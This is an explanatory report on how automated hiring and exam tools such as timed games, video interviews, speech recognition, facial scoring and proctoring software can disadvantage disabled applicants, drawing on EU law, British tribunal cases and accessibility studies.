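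These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and education. Makers and buyers need to check which date applies to them. A disabled applicant who wants to bring her own claim relies mainly on national laws that implement a directive from 2000, which already requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation.

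Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. An interview program that rated Ruth's nervousness from her voice would be illegal in the EU. Emotify, as the ACLU describes it, would probably not fall under the ban, because it asks applicants to judge other people's emotions. A program that measured Ruth's speaking pace without inferring how she felt would probably fall outside the ban too.

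## Separating the skill being measured from the way it is tested

Nearly all of these legal rules depend on the construct, meaning what a test is supposed to measure. An employer that buys a ready-made evaluator can easily take the construct from the vendor's brochure without thinking it through. The first practical step is therefore to write down the construct and then list every other skill the assessment demands.

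### How to audit a construct

Robert Mislevy and colleagues at the American test maker Educational Testing Service developed evidence-centred design around 2000. Designers who follow it first decide what they want to claim about a person, then what behaviour would support that claim, and only then what task would bring out that behaviour. An employer that starts with the task because it already pays for video interview software may end up measuring whatever a video interview can record.

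Someone auditing an existing assessment can follow the same order, starting with the job or course. On the support desk where Ruth applied, staff might have to find out what went wrong, fix it or pass it on, and leave the customer less angry. The auditor then names evidence that a person can do these things, such as a role play with a difficult caller or a reply to a real complaint.

The next step is to list the access skills. The barriers Rodriguez and Thurlow describe work well as a checklist: physical (can the person operate the controls?), perceptive (can they see and hear the material?), receptive (can they understand the wording?), emotive (can they stay calm enough to answer?) and cognitive (can they keep the question in mind?).

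Finally, for each item on the list, the auditor asks whether a person could do the work without it. If so, the assessment should not score it and should depend on it as little as possible. The auditor has to take into account the adjustments the employer would make on the job, because someone who will use a screen reader at her desk does not need to read small print in the test. Asking several people who do the job also helps, because a manager who has seen it done only one way may mistake that way for a requirement.

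When the assessment is software, the auditor has to examine the individual features it measures. Communication may be a good skill to test for a support desk job, but if the program measures it by words per minute and the share of silence, the employer has in effect defined communication as talking quickly.

Designers who use universal design for assessment, an approach borrowed from architecture, ask similar questions before a test exists and for everyone who might take it. As Rodriguez and Thurlow describe it, they define the construct precisely and then deliberately choose features such as font size, testing time and language difficulty. Under universal design for learning, a related teaching framework, people should also have several ways to express what they know. Designers have to define the construct first because they cannot tell whether a written answer may replace a spoken one until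 they have decided whether speech is part of the construct. Rodriguez and Thurlow find that test makers have only partially applied universal design, and that applying it fully would eliminate much of the need for accommodations.

### A data analyst's interview

For example, in 2019 a public authority in northern England advertised for a part-time data analyst. Employment Tribunals' *Mr A Yaqub v West Yorkshire Combined Authority* reproduces much of the job description. The authority interviewed the shortlisted candidates in person. Suppose it had instead used a timed video interview, with two minutes for each answer and software to score both what candidates said and how they said it.

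| What the interview demands | What the job documents list | Could someone lack it and still do the work? | What the employer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to clean and check a large data set | Experience of cleansing and validating data | No | Score it |
| Explaining a finding to people who are not analysts | Reports for a range of audiences; presenting results to stakeholders | No | Score whether the explanation is clear and correct |
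| Speaking fluently at an ordinary pace | "Good communication skills" | Yes | Take pace and pauses out of the score |
| Composing an answer within two minutes | Nothing about deadlines this short | Probably, but ask the team | Allow more time or send the questions in advance |
| Recalling a past project unaided | Experience, but not memory for it | Yes | Allow notes |
| Looking at the camera | Nothing | Yes | Stop measuring gaze |
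| Nothing that tests listening | Listening to clients and interpreting their needs | No | Add a task that tests it |

The last row shows that an audit can find gaps as well as barriers. A recorded interview cannot show whether someone listens to clients, and it includes no data to analyse, although analysis is most of the job. A short exercise with a messy spreadsheet would give better evidence for the central claim and depend less on speech.

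"Good communication skills" needs the most care. The analyst has to present results to stakeholders, so the authority could reasonably ask for a spoken presentation if those meetings are held in speech. The standard would then be whether the audience understands the findings, and a candidate can meet it using slides and speaking at his own pace. STAMMA, a British charity for people who stammer, also distinguishes good communication skills from fluency in its advice to employers.

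In the actual case, Mr Yaqub, who has a stammer, argued that the authority should have identified what communication the role required and how to assess it. The panel let his ten-minute presentation run for about twenty minutes, and he accepted that he had been able to express the content he wanted. The presentation was worth at most three of the 33 points. The tribunal dismissed his claim.

### *Government Legal Service v Brookes*

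The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *The Government Legal Service v Ms T Brookes* (2017) is the fullest judicial treatment of an automated test that did not separate the skill being measured from the format. Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied in 2015 to become a trainee solicitor with the Government Legal Service, which received several thousand applications a year for about 35 places. The first stage of recruitment was a computer-marked situational judgement test, in which applicants pick from a list of responses to work situations.

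Brookes contacted the recruiters before applications opened. She wanted to give short written answers to the same questions. Four days later they told her that no alternative format was available. They offered extra time, which was of little use in a test without a time limit, and a guaranteed interview if she passed this test and two later ones. She took the multiple-choice test and scored 12 out of 22, below the pass mark of 14, which the service set after everyone had finished.

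The service argued that the multiple-choice format could not be separated from the competency being tested, which was the ability to make effective decisions. A consultant testified that the answers came from trainees already in post and had a continuous link to how well those trainees performed. He concluded that the format could show "for certain" whether an applicant had the competency. The service also argued that autistic people's difficulties went beyond the format, because they lacked the necessary analytical ability, judgement and capacity to deal with ambiguity. Its witnesses added that written answers would cost more and introduce subjective marking.

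Brookes did not dispute that the service needed to measure decision-making. She argued that it could keep the test and let a few people answer in writing if they asked to.

The employment tribunal agreed with her. It found that neither side's medical expert directly supported the claim that autistic applicants lacked the underlying abilities. It accepted that using two formats would make answers harder to compare and marking less objective, but found that these drawbacks did not outweigh the disadvantage to her. It also found that the service had refused "on principle rather than on practical grounds".

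At best, the consultant's evidence showed that successful trainees tended to choose certain options, not that someone who struggles with the multiple-choice format makes bad decisions. The practical objection is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2015, because software can now mark short written answers cheaply, though an employer would have to check that it marks them fairly.

It was harder to decide whether the format had disadvantaged Brookes herself. Her psychiatrist said that some autistic people do well on such tests because they think logically. The service's psychiatrist thought the test would put people with Asperger's at a disadvantage but had never met her. The tribunal called the medical evidence inconclusive and considered what else it knew about her. She had difficulty imagining hypothetical situations, which fitted both experts' descriptions of the people likely to struggle.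 Her psychiatrist had earlier advised against ambiguous questions in her university exams, and she had earned her degree with adjustments. Another university accepted that short written answers should replace multiple choice where appropriate. She had worked as a paralegal, which involves practical decisions, and the tribunal found her intelligent and capable. Only one of the few applicants who had declared autism or Asperger's had passed. Nobody offered another explanation for her score, so the tribunal concluded that she had failed because of her Asperger's.

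Brookes's failure alone would have been weak evidence that the format put her at a disadvantage. Suppose a capable applicant has a 40 percent chance of failing if the format doesn't affect her, and a 70 percent chance if it works against her. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the format worked against Brookes should raise that to about 64 percent on learning that she failed. Most of the case therefore rested on her history. Employment Law Worldview, a blog for employers, points out that perhaps several hundred non-disabled applicants missed the pass mark as narrowly, and suggests that some employers may find the standard of proof "disconcertingly low".

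The appeal tribunal found nothing wrong with the first tribunal's reasoning. It added that the first tribunal had not needed to find that Asperger's caused the failure, since it was enough that the format made the test substantially harder for Brookes to pass. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better. The appeal failed because the service disputed the facts again instead of identifying an error of law. Brookes, who represented herself throughout, received £860, and the tribunal recommended that the service apologise in writing and review whether its testing could be more flexible.

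The decision does not make multiple-choice tests unlawful. Nobody tested whether Brookes would have scored 14 with written answers, but after the decision, an employer that refuses to try another format is poorly placed to rely on that uncertainty.

BT, the telecoms company, also lost a case over a similar test. It rejected an autistic applicant, Mr Meier, because of his low score on a "situational strengths test", although he had asked to move on to the next stage. Irwin Mitchell's *Autistic job seeker with 'hidden disability' awarded £18,400 compensation* lists the remaining stages as a Skype interview, an assessment centre and another interview. When later stages measure the same skill, an employer can sometimes let applicants skip a test that does not suit them.

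### When the format is part of the skill

The Government Legal Service had relied on *Lowe v Cabinet Office*, in which an employment tribunal treated the method of testing and the competency as effectively the same thing. The tribunal in *Brookes* distinguished that case, and one employment tribunal's decision does not bind another. The argument can still be right where the facts support it. Employment Law Worldview gives the example of hammering nails in straight, which a written paper cannot test.

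It is less obvious whether speed is part of the skill being measured. Justin Burke, who has multiple sclerosis, was retraining as a solicitor at the College of Law. According to Employment Cases Update's *Burke v The College of Law & Anor*, the college gave him 60 percent extra time, rest breaks, his own room and paid accommodation nearby. He wanted to take each examination at home over several days. In British law, education providers and qualification bodies have no duty to adjust a "competence standard", which is a standard they apply to determine whether someone has a particular level of ability. The employment tribunal found that the time limit was a competence standard but the location and supervision were not, and the appeal tribunal agreed in 2011. Witnesses had explained that solicitors work to tight deadlines and often bill by time, and that the examinations were meant to imitate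 this pressure.

Burke's lawyer asked why, if speed was the standard, the college had already given him 60 percent more time. The appeal tribunal replied that an examiner may relax a standard without being required to, and that some extra time can preserve the nature of a test even if unlimited time would change it. One witness put the limit at double the original time.

When the case reached the Court of Appeal, a judge who gave permission for the appeal suggested that working under time pressure might be a competence, but that a particular time limit might be only one way of testing it. According to Employment Cases Update's *Burke v The College of Law & Anor* (2012), the court expressly left this question open and dismissed the appeal because the college had made reasonable adjustments anyway. The distinction is sound because, although the evidence showed that solicitors need to work quickly,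 an examiner would still have to explain why the necessary speed corresponds to three hours and not four.

The answer can also differ between examinations. In the Employment Tribunal case *Mr K Hirani vs Institute and Faculty of Actuaries*, a judge had already decided that the time allowed in one actuarial examination related to a competence standard, but the tribunal still had to consider the other examinations separately.

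In 2024 the High Court set out a more useful approach to these cases in *University of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart*. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student whose mental health problems made it very hard for her to speak in assessments, had to explain her laboratory work in interviews and at a student conference. After her death, her father sued the university. The university argued that explaining experiments aloud was a core competence of a professional scientist, so it had no duty to adjust the requirement.

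The court recommended asking what competence an assessment measures, what standard someone must meet, and which parts of the process are only methods of finding out whether they meet it. Its example was an oral French examination. If the examiners want to know how fluently someone speaks French, the criteria for fluency are the standard and the examination is the method. The examiners do not have to lower the criteria, but they might have to change the room, the number of people present or how far in advance the student sees the questions.

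The university lost largely because of its paperwork. Only one of the physics degree's 31 intended learning outcomes mentioned spoken presentation, and it was not assigned to the laboratory module. According to the family's analysis, none of the module's 13 marking criteria covered how well a student spoke. The trial judge concluded that the interviews tested knowledge and understanding, which students could also show in other ways, such as by text. An employer should expect a court to read its scoring rules in the same way, so it needs to decide which skill it is measuring before a dispute starts.

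Ordinary employers have no exemption for competence standards, so they must argue that a requirement is proportionate or that the proposed change is unreasonable. The Judicial Appointments Commission won *Mr Jonathan Rackham v Judicial Appointments Commission* (Employment Tribunals, 2023), a case brought by an autistic applicant for two tribunal posts. Like Brookes, he objected to a multiple-choice situational test, and the commission accepted that it put him at a disadvantage. It offered him 100 minutes instead of 40, or 200 minutes if he answered by email, and said someone he knew could help him. He turned this down and wanted simplified questions in another format, or a mock scenario.

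The tribunal held that complex hypothetical questions reflect the work of tribunal members, who have to choose between competing arguments. This is a good reason not to simplify the questions, but a weaker reason to insist on multiple choice, because tribunal members give reasons for their decisions rather than pick them from a list. The commission's best point may have been that it was willing to negotiate, whereas the Government Legal Service refused on principle.

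### Constructs that overlap with disability

An audit works best when the construct and the disability are clearly different, such as knowledge of physics and fear of speaking. It is harder to apply when the construct seems to describe a non-disabled person. Rodriguez and Thurlow note that the usual definition of accessibility hides an ambiguity because it takes the "target construct" as given. They are mainly concerned with culture and language in schools, but the same objection applies to disability. If an employer defines professionalism as steady eye contact and easy small talk, it can test exactly what it intended to and still exclude capable autistic people.

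British law allows for this objection. The High Court noted in *Abrahart* that a university need not adjust a competence standard for one student, but must justify having the standard at all if it disadvantages disabled people as a group.

Some jobs require speed. A simultaneous interpreter cannot fall two minutes behind the speaker. The Judicial Appointments Commission listed speed in absorbing large amounts of complex information among its competencies, and a slow member could delay a hearing for everyone. Critics object that timed tests often measure something other than the speed a job requires. An analyst who needs four minutes to compose a two-minute answer may still deliver every weekly report on time. The employer should therefore name the task, the deadline and the consequence of missing it, and test speed over a similar period.

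**Fluency.** Employers can often show that a job involves speaking, and tribunals have accepted this as a reason for relying on interviews. In *Mr S Glasson v The Insolvency Service* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2024), a man with a stammer missed a promotion by one point. He objected that the agency gave more weight to oral answers than to written answers and technical skills. FSP's *Did an oral job interview discriminate against a disabled applicant* reports that the tribunal found this weighting justified, partly because the role required oral communication. The tribunal also considered that he had scored well overall and that the interviews took place during the pandemic. The appeal tribunal dismissed his appeal.

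A job that requires speaking does not necessarily require fluency. Ruth's employer could justify scoring her on whether callers understand her and whether she solves their problems, but her pauses matter only if they make her worse at either of these.

**Emotional intelligence.** In *D Boland v Office for National Statistics*, an employment tribunal case, an autistic software engineer objected to the agency scoring him on his ability to "mediate and mend relationships". He wanted the agency to assess this ability "via autistic communication" and list it openly among the essential criteria. The agency wanted a technical lead who could also handle complex conversations with other parts of the civil service. The tribunal dismissed his claims in July 2025.

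Both sides have a point. Technical leads do have to settle disagreements, and an employer would be foolish to ignore evidence that a candidate makes them worse. But people can settle disagreements in different ways, such as setting out each side's position in writing, which a panel looking for warmth and tact might not credit. The sociologist Damian Milton argues that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he calls the "double empathy problem". If he is right, a non-autistic panel's impression of an autistic candidate partly reflects the panel's own difficulty understanding the candidate. A test of matching faces to emotions, such as Emotify, is even less closely related to the job, since a person may read faces well and handle conflict badly, or the reverse. Evidence of how candidates resolve an actual disagreement would be more relevant to both sides' concerns.

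**Fit** is the hardest of the four to defend as a construct, because the word can mean anything from sharing an organisation's aims to resembling the people already there. A test can also reward resemblance without anyone mentioning fit, as happened when the Government Legal Service treated its existing trainees' answers as the right ones. The better argument for fit is that colleagues depend on each other, and one person who hides mistakes or refuses to share information can damage a whole team. An employer can name behaviours like these, ask for evidence of them and check whether a disabled applicant could show them differently. An employer that cannot say which behaviours it means has no construct to measure and should remove fit from the score.

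## Where test formats, speech scoring and video scoring fail

An employer can define a skill carefully and still buy a tool that cannot measure it in everyone. The risk is greatest with tools that record behaviour, because they treat clicks, sounds, facial movements or word choices as evidence about a person, and a disability can change any of these. Researchers have measured speech recognition errors in some detail. There is less evidence on games and video interviews, and much of it comes from small studies in which disabled people tried the tools or talked about them.

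### Timed games and personality tests

Some employers screen applicants with short computer games. In one, the player clicks a button to inflate a cartoon balloon and must collect it before it bursts. The balloon bursts after a random number of clicks. The score is supposed to show, among other things, how willing the player is to take risks. That assumes clicking takes everyone the same effort. A player with arthritis may stop early because her hand hurts, and the software will record her as cautious.

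The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that works on digital rights, tested this game and others with disabled people. Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) recruited 17 participants for the study, *Screened Out*. Eleven were looking for hourly work or likely to do so, and six were lawyers or law students. Their disabilities included low vision, deafness, autism, brain injury and limited mobility. Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2026) later presented the work in *Disqualified by Disability* at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers.

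Between November 2023 and May 2024, each participant attempted up to eight simulated hiring assessments in two sessions of up to two hours, and then gave an hour-long interview. The assessments came from websites that help job seekers practise. They included a personality questionnaire, four games, a situational judgement test and a recorded video interview, plus a reasoning test for the lawyers.

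Nine of the 17 participants could not finish at least one assessment because of their disability. Seven of the other eight scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. Results were worst on the arithmetic game, which showed four bubbles at a time, each containing a sum. Players had to click the sums that matched a target number before the bubbles vanished. Seven participants could not complete it, and nine of the other ten scored below the fifth percentile.

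Most blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers, which turn text into speech, could not read the assessments. Only two of the seven people with vision disabilities completed the arithmetic game, and they scored in the first and third percentiles. One blind participant got through the balloon game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which few applicants would know how to do. One of the two websites offered 25 percent more time, and the other offered no accommodations.

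The results of the situational judgement test, which had 18 workplace scenarios with four responses to each, are harder to explain. Of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities, one could not finish, three scored below the tenth percentile, and the others scored in the 22nd, 67th and 72nd percentiles. Some of them could clearly handle the test, and nobody measured how well any of them make decisions at work. A lawyer with a brain injury had scored in the fourth percentile on one of the games, but she said she takes depositions and argues motions in court.

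The study had no comparison group of non-disabled people, so some of its figures need careful interpretation. Anyone who takes seven tests has about a 30 percent chance of falling below the fifth percentile on at least one by luck alone, if the tests are unrelated. Two or three of the eight people who finished every test might therefore have done so by chance, but seven did. The arithmetic result is stronger, because nine of the ten people who completed that game scored in a range where about 5 percent of people would be expected to score. Some of the gap could arise because the scores were compared with those of people who use practice websites, who may be better at these games than ordinary applicants. Luria and colleagues also could not confirm that the practice tests were identical to the ones employers buy.

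A study like this can show that a barrier exists and how it works. If a competent screen-reader user cannot find the buttons, the game is inaccessible to her, and a larger sample would not change that. But 17 people are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random from all disabled job seekers, nine out of 17 would be consistent with a true rate from about 30 to 75 percent. A study this small can also miss a barrier entirely, since one that affects one in ten disabled applicants has about a 17 percent chance of affecting none of the participants.

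Personality questionnaires may give a misleading score even to a person who can read and answer every question. The one in this study had 90 statements, such as "I enjoy working with others". A deaf applicant may disagree because her last employer held long meetings without captions, although she gets on well with colleagues who write or sign. The questionnaire then scores her as unsociable, when the problem was her employer's meetings. The study's evidence on this is mainly participants' own views, and several objected that fixed answers left no room to explain their reasoning.

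Developers can fix some of these faults easily. For example, an employer can test arithmetic with plain text questions that work with a screen reader instead of a game with bubbles. Luria and colleagues recommend that employers have workers with a wide range of disabilities try an assessment before using it on applicants. Such a trial would have quickly revealed the problem with the arithmetic game. It would be less effective for a questionnaire that everyone can complete, where the employer has to ask whether the trait being measured matters for the job.

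### Speech recognition

In Ruth's interview, software had to turn her speech into text before anything could score its content. Developers judge such software by its word error rate. *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps* gives the usual calculation, which adds up the wrong, missing and inserted words and divides by the total number of words:

Word error rate = (wrong + missing + inserted words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

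A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100 percent if the software inserts enough words. According to the same source, recognisers do best on speech that resembles their training data.

The speech of someone who stammers can be transcribed correctly in two ways, either as the words she intended or as everything she said, including repetitions. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 openly available speech recognisers against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 interview clips of people who stammer. The table shows six of the recognisers.

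| Recogniser | Error rate against the intended words | Error rate against everything said |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% | 21.95% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 16.13% | 25.01% |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% | 28.30% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 17.20% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 34.26% | 34.75% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | 72.76% | 66.04% |

The ranking changes because the recognisers work differently. Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already transcribed, so they tend to leave out repeated syllables. NVIDIA's CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps more of the repetition.

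Smoothing works well when the software guesses right, but a wrong guess can produce a fluent phrase that the speaker never said. One speaker in the study said "just kind of bureaucratic stuff", with a false start on "bureaucratic", and Canary wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". Another said "I had therapy", and Canary wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." A program that scores content would treat this as a rambling answer, and a manager who read only the transcript might too.

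At Canary's error rate, about 22 of the 160 words Ruth can say in two minutes would be transcribed wrongly. The study had no fluent speakers for comparison, so it cannot show how many of these errors stammering caused. Toyin and colleagues did find that the best recognisers handled prolonged sounds well but repeated fragments or groups of syllables badly, so two applicants who stammer equally often may get transcripts that differ greatly in accuracy.

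An employer should also ask what the scoring program does with the text. If it scores content, it needs the words the speaker intended. But if it counts repetitions or hesitations as poor communication, better speech recognition would hurt Ruth by recording more of them. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and surveyed 70 people, including adults who stammer and speech therapists. They found that researchers' priorities often differ from what these people need.

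Speech recognition error rates are higher for people with dysarthria, a group of conditions in which nerve or muscle damage makes speech slurred, uneven or hard to control. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that earlier studies frequently found error rates above 30 percent for moderate dysarthria and above 60 percent for severe cases. Newer recognisers may do better, but *DARS* (2026) attributes Whisper's poor performance to its training on some 680,000 hours of speech, almost all of it typical. *Automated Assessment of Word- and Sentence-Level Speech Intelligibility* adds that people with speech disorders differ greatly from one another, so collecting recordings from a few of them may not help the rest.

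Speech recognition may work worst for deaf speakers. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, ran 850 recordings of deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing speakers through commercial recognisers. The ACLU, which relies on the study in a legal complaint, says it found that the recognisers performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got every other word wrong on average.

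If each word has an even chance of being transcribed correctly, a four-word phrase such as "offered him a refund" comes through intact about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent at 95 percent accuracy. Real errors tend to cluster, so some phrases would survive better than this and others worse, but a program cannot sensibly score the content of a transcript in which half the words are wrong.

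Speech recognisers also make more errors with some accents and dialects. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and her colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35 percent for the Black speakers and 19 percent for the white ones. Those systems are now old. More recently, the legal researcher Natalie Sheard examined figures from a company that sells AI interviews. The company reported an error rate below 10 percent for English speakers in the United States and between 12 and 22 percent for people with various foreign accents. These figures suggest that some applicants could have twice as many errors in their transcripts as others.

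Researchers are trying several repairs, including training a recogniser further on artificial examples of the speech it handles badly, as *DARS* does for dysarthria. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that training Whisper on synthetic stammered speech reduced its errors on both stammered and fluent speech. Adding fluent recordings to the training made results on stammered speech worse, and the researchers could not fully explain why. A buyer should still ask for results on recordings of real people who stammer, since artificial stammering may leave out the features that cause the most errors.

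Another fix is to adapt the speech recogniser to one person. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) does this for deaf speakers during live conversation. An applicant with two minutes to answer has no time for this, but an employer could invite her to record practice sentences beforehand.

Employers could use human transcribers instead, but *Towards more robust speech interactions for deaf and hard of hearing users* warns that some deaf speech is too difficult for human listeners too, at least when they work alone. Written or signed answers may be the only fair option for these applicants. If speech is not part of what the test is meant to measure, typed answers also remove the need for transcription. A cheaper safeguard is to let all applicants check and correct their transcripts before scoring. Some recognisers also give a confidence score for each word, which is useful only if the score drops when the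 word is wrong.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The most detailed public allegation of this kind of failure concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) sets out her account. She applied in 2024 for promotion to seasonal manager after three tax seasons as a team lead supporting about 400 colleagues. Intuit asked her to complete a video interview on a platform run by HireVue, a well-known vendor of recorded interviews.

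D.K. says she asked for human-typed captions because parts of the interview were spoken and had no subtitles, and that Intuit did not provide them. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a summary by lawyers on her side, adds that Intuit had told her the questions would have subtitles. She did not get the job. Her feedback was about her communication style and advised her to "practice active listening".

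The complaint also argues that HireVue's software probably transcribed her speech badly and scored her on that transcript. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and rested on a false assumption, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also called the allegations meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

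If HireVue is right, the argument about speech recognition fails, however poorly recognisers handle deaf speech in general. The complaint includes no transcript of D.K.'s interview, and its account of what "likely" happened to her is based on published studies. But the captioning claim does not depend on AI, because a deaf applicant who cannot hear the questions is at a disadvantage even if a person watches the whole recording.

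The complaint gives better evidence about speech recognition from an earlier job. When D.K. answered customers' calls, Intuit used software to check how closely she followed a script. Her score was low even though customers rated her highly. She and her manager concluded that the software was mishearing her and wrongly reporting that she had departed from the script. According to the complaint, Intuit told her that it could not measure her use of the script more accurately and moved her from calls to text chat. This too is one side's account, but it suggests a check that any employer could run. Someone should listen to the recordings when an automated score disagrees sharply with several other measures of the same person's work.

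### Scoring faces and gaze

Programs that score a face usually classify its expression and treat the result as a sign of a mood or trait, such as enthusiasm. They may misclassify a face changed by a stroke, an injury or Parkinson's disease. Even a correct classification may reveal little about how the person feels. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed the research and found that people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

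The video interview in the Center for Democracy and Technology's study used this kind of software to give each of nine answers a label such as "happy", "neutral" or "angry". Among the 14 participants who completed the interview, 40 percent of the labels were "neutral", 18 percent "angry" and 17 percent "surprise". Only one participant was labelled "happy", for two answers, and the software labelled that person's other seven answers "disgust". One participant had severe facial injuries from a shotgun and cannot really smile or frown.

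Luria and colleagues say they do not know how the software labels non-disabled people, who may also look neutral or cross when they talk to a webcam, so the labels do not show that it misreads disabled faces in particular. They do suggest that the program is a poor measure of enthusiasm in anybody, since a person is unlikely to feel disgust throughout seven job interview answers.

A more direct test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the score changes. Journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster did this in 2021 with a product from Retorio that estimated personality from video. An actress gave the same answers with and without glasses and a headscarf, and the scores changed. They also changed when the journalists added a bookshelf to the background. The test involved one product and few people, but an employer could repeat it in an afternoon on any product it is considering.

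Software that rewards eye contact can measure only whether someone looks toward the camera. A deaf applicant who sits 55 centimetres from her screen and reads captions 20 centimetres below the webcam is looking about 20 degrees below it. Someone with nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily, can't hold a steady gaze. Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or distracting, so they may have to choose between looking attentive and thinking about the question.

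The simplest fix is to stop scoring faces and gaze. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, saying the analysis added little predictive power beyond the applicant's words. Employers whose vendors still use facial analysis should ask how much accuracy they would lose by turning it off.

Vendors have some evidence for scoring the words people say in interviews. In 2024 a team that included HireVue staff published a study of the company's automated interview scores in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. The scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of the same interviews and 0.24 with measures of job performance in five organisations. Average differences between demographic groups were small. A correlation of 0.24 means the scores account for about 6 percent of the variation in performance, which is modest but can be useful to an employer that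 hires hundreds of people.

These averages would look much the same if the scores were meaningless for the one applicant in a hundred who stammers. The team noted how little published research there was on the psychometric properties of such interviews. There is even less evidence on disabled candidates. A convincing study would ask disabled and non-disabled people the same questions, have the software and trained interviewers who can understand the candidates score the answers, and compare both sets of scores with the candidates' performance at work. Until a vendor can produce something like this, an employer has no good reason to assume that the published validity figures apply to Ruth.

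Disabled applicants' views of these interviews are better documented. For *Surveilling Suitability*, another CHI conference paper, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) held five focus groups with 11 disabled people in total and interviewed eight more individually. Nine of the 19 had taken an AI interview. The researchers asked participants about their experiences of being interviewed, then showed them a HireVue marketing video and explained in stages how such software might turn expressions and voice into a score.

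Participants objected that the software would reward non-disabled ways of looking and speaking. An autistic participant expected to lose points for tone and eye contact. Participants also missed having someone to talk to. One who has periods of "brain fog" said that being able to ask an interviewer to clarify a question was very important to her performance. Others use interviews to find out about the employer. One woman with cerebral palsy notices whether the interviewer, seeing her limp, offers her the choice of stairs or lift, and she can't learn this kind of thing from a recorded interview. A few participants, though, liked being able to record answers at home, at a time that suited them.

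These accounts reveal needs that an accuracy study would miss, such as the need to judge whether a workplace is safe. They are weaker evidence about what the software does. The researchers told participants that "AI like HireVue" analyses facial expressions, several years after HireVue announced that it had stopped. They also described features that automatically detect disability, though they acknowledged that it is unclear how these work. Many of the fears that participants voiced were therefore reactions to the researchers' description. Kameswaran and colleagues note that none of the nine participants who had taken AI interviews had succeeded with them. But if each had taken one interview, and one such interview in ten leads to a job, there would be a 39 percent chance that all nine would fail anyway.

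### Exam monitoring

Exam monitoring (remote proctoring) software commonly flags candidates for looking away from the screen, speaking, leaving the chair or having a second person in view. A disability can be an innocent explanation for any of these. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may make sudden movements and sounds, a blind candidate's screen reader reads aloud throughout the exam, and a candidate with Crohn's disease may need to leave the room. In its complaint about Criteria, which sells Emotify, the ACLU also raises concerns about the company's monitoring tools.

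In 2021, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested how well one product, Proctorio, detects cheating. They had 30 students take an exam, and told six to cheat and five to answer honestly but act nervous. The software flagged none of the six cheats, and a human reviewer from the company caught one. Six is a small sample, but a university relying on Proctorio to catch most cheats would have expected a better result.

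Monitoring software flagged more than a third of the nearly 9,000 candidates who took California's online bar examination in October 2020, and the examiners cleared the great majority of them after reviewing the recordings. A 2022 study of 357 American university students found that the monitoring software was significantly more likely to flag those with darker skin. Comparable figures for disabled candidates are harder to find, partly because examiners seldom record both who is disabled and who was flagged.

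A high rate of false alarms can make a flag almost useless as evidence of cheating. Suppose 2 percent of candidates cheat, and the software flags 60 percent of cheats and 5 percent of honest candidates. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 12 cheats and 49 honest candidates, so a flagged person has about a 20 percent chance of being a cheat. Now suppose the software flags 40 percent of honest candidates who have frequent tics. A flagged person in this group has only a 3 percent chance of being a cheat, barely above the 2 percent chance before the exam. An examiner who treats the two flags alike will accuse a far larger share of the innocent people in the second group.

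Vendors usually reply that the software only refers recordings to a human, who decides, but this safeguard works only if someone reviews the recordings. ProctorU, another large monitoring company, stopped selling software-only monitoring in 2021 because, it said, schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11 percent of the sessions its software flagged. Reviewers also need to know what innocent behaviour might have triggered a flag. An examination board can ask candidates beforehand whether anything they do might trigger one, switch off those triggers and tell the reviewer what to ignore. If it cannot do this, it can offer a supervised room, where an invigilator can see, for example, that a voice comes from a screen reader.

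### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and some employers use detectors to check whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model can predict each word from the ones before it. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

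A four-word phrase whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8. With less expected words, at probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, the perplexity rises to about 8. Language models tend to produce likely words, so a detector treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. This assumes that human writers are less predictable. But people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and keep to sentence patterns they know are correct, which makes their writing predictable too.

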